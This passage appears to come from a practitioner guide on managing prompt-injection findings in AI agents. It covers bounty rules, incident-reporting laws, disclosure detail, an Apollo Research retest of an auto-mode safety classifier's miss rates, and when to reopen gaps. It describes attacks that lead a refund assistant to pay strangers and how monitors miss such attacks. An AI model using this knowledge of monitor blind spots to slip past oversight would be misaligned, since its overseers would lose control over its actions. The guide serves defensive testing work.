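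Some companies pay finders through bug bounties, but the rules may exclude the failures that matter most for an assistant. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly. Anthropic later ran bounties specifically for jailbreaks. OpenAI's exclusion is understandable, because a company can't pay for every odd answer. A better rule might be to pay when the finder can show an unauthorised effect at a stated rate, such as obtaining another customer's address in 5 of 50 attempts. Before testing a supplier's product, a finder should check that the bounty rules cover that kind of attack, since they may also determine which tests the company permits.

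### Legal duties to report incidents

The main AI laws on incident reporting apply to model developers and to providers of systems classed as high-risk.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, once it applies | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
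| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

These duties concern serious harm. In California, for example, reportable incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The shop's gap would probably fall outside all four, because the shop didn't develop its model, a refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, and £60 sent to a stranger is far below these thresholds.

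Data-protection law is more likely to affect the shop. If a real attack exposed Lena's address, the shop would have 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The record should therefore include the time staff first knew of it. If testers find a gap using invented customers, the test exposes nobody's data, but the shop should still search its old logs in case someone else found the gap earlier.

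### How much detail to publish

Detailed publication lets other businesses test for the same flaw and lets outsiders check the finder's claims. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company has fixed a problem it says it has fixed. Jia and colleagues limited the examples they printed but released their code and data, arguing that open discussion of failures helps people build better safeguards.

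Publication also helps attackers, perhaps more than it does with ordinary software. OWASP sets its threat multiplier at 0.97 for a flaw with a published demonstration, close to the 1.0 for a flaw under active attack. OWASP reasons that many attacks on agents are written in plain language that anyone can copy, and that AI tools can turn a description into a working attack. Businesses that run their own copy of the software may take months to install a repair and remain exposed until they do.

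Testing provides another reason for secrecy, since a published test set soon stops measuring how a detector handles new attacks.

I think the best default is to publish the type of attack, what the attacker needs, the success rate, the control that failed and the repair, but to share the exact attack text only with people who need it to test or fix the system. Withholding the text protects less when the flaw is simple, because anyone who reads that a refund service sends money to whatever account it is given can work out the attack. For such a flaw, the timing of publication matters more than the amount of detail, so the finder should normally wait until the repair is in place before publishing.

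### Retesting on attacks the developer hasn't seen

In a two-week pilot on Claude Code's auto mode, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, checked whether a repair also worked against attacks that were not already known. Its testers inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the code repository.

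Apollo retested the classifier on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across this set and the set shared with Anthropic, the combined miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

To see how these figures fit together, suppose the unseen set had contained 1,000 attacks and started with the same 12% miss rate.

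| Before the changes | Attacks | Missed after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 120 | About 60 |
| Caught | 880 | About 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 78 |

The 18 new misses cancel nearly a third of the 60 gains. If Apollo had retested only the attacks that got through the first time, it would have found all the gains and none of the new misses. The difference between the 7.8% result and the reported 7% may be due to rounding or to better results on the attacks that Anthropic had seen.

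This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic received. It is weaker evidence of how large the improvement was, because Anthropic's account omits the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also omits the false-positive rate after the changes, so the classifier may simply block more of everything. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

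Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations but gives no figures. Apollo sells its own monitoring product, and Anthropic chose to publish the result, so a fully independent replication would be useful.

### Fixed, mitigated or accepted

After the retest, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks, so the gap had become smaller without closing. A record needs separate terms for these outcomes:

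- **Fixed:** the repair removes the root cause. The original attack, new variants and other routes to the same harm all fail in a retest, and legitimate requests still work.
- **Mitigated:** the attack can still succeed, but less often or with less damage. The record gives the remaining rate and the largest likely loss.
- **Accepted:** someone with the authority to bear the loss has decided to leave the gap open, and has recorded the reason, any conditions and a date for review.

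Weng and colleagues' repairs show why a retest needs more than the original attack. After patching, the original attack failed against all 38 mechanisms, and a variant failed against 35. But the researchers considered only 23 completely blocked, with no variant or parallel route left. The other 15 would count as mitigated. Blocking some of them completely required judging meaning, which can't be done with a fixed pattern, and others needed stronger isolation than a small patch could add.

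Before anyone marks the gap fixed, the owner should search for other code that uses the same kind of input without checking it. In GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, an earlier repair cleaned up unsafe text in two of the places where the program displays it, but missed a third. The shop could make the same mistake by correcting the refund service but not a voucher tool that also takes its recipient from the model.

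Accepting a risk is reasonable when the repair would cost more than the harm, as it might for a flaw that lets customers claim a £2 delivery charge twice, but only while the conditions for accepting it still hold. Khoj, an open-source personal assistant, has an optional tool for fetching web pages that can also reach private addresses on the network. In a note, a developer warned against enabling it on installations with more than one user, but nothing else enforced that condition. Once an administrator enabled the tool, every user's chat could use it, and Weng and colleagues fetched an internal page from an ordinary account.

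### When to reopen a gap

A successful variant should reopen a gap immediately, as should a real incident with the same cause. Other changes should trigger a retest, even if nothing has gone wrong:

- The supplier changes the model or the detector, or the shop changes its system prompt.
- The assistant gets a new tool, a new source of text or a higher refund limit.
- Someone removes an interim measure or another control that the decision relied on.
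- The review date for an accepted risk arrives.

Apollo plans to start new rounds of testing when a developer releases a new version of its monitor, or when models become riskier, for example by taking irreversible actions through mistakes or overeagerness. The second trigger matters because an unchanged monitor can become inadequate as the agent it watches becomes more capable.

Model changes matter most for gaps that nobody has managed to exploit. In Weng and colleagues' tests, 22 of the 60 mechanisms never triggered. In 15 of those cases, the attack failed only because the model, or a safety filter run by its host, declined to produce the dangerous output, so the missing check remained a gap. A team that had closed those 15 as "not exploitable" would have to reopen them all when it switched models, and it could do so only if it had recorded the refusal as the reason each attack failed.

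Since a hosted model can change without notice, the shop also needs to run a small set of tests on a schedule. It could send the 40 courier notes and a sample of legitimate refund requests through the test copy every week. The refund service should never pay a stranger. If forbidden calls to the service jump from 20 to 90 but it still pays no stranger, the refund gap remains closed. However, something has changed in the model or the detector, and the shop should retest every gap whose closure depended on either.
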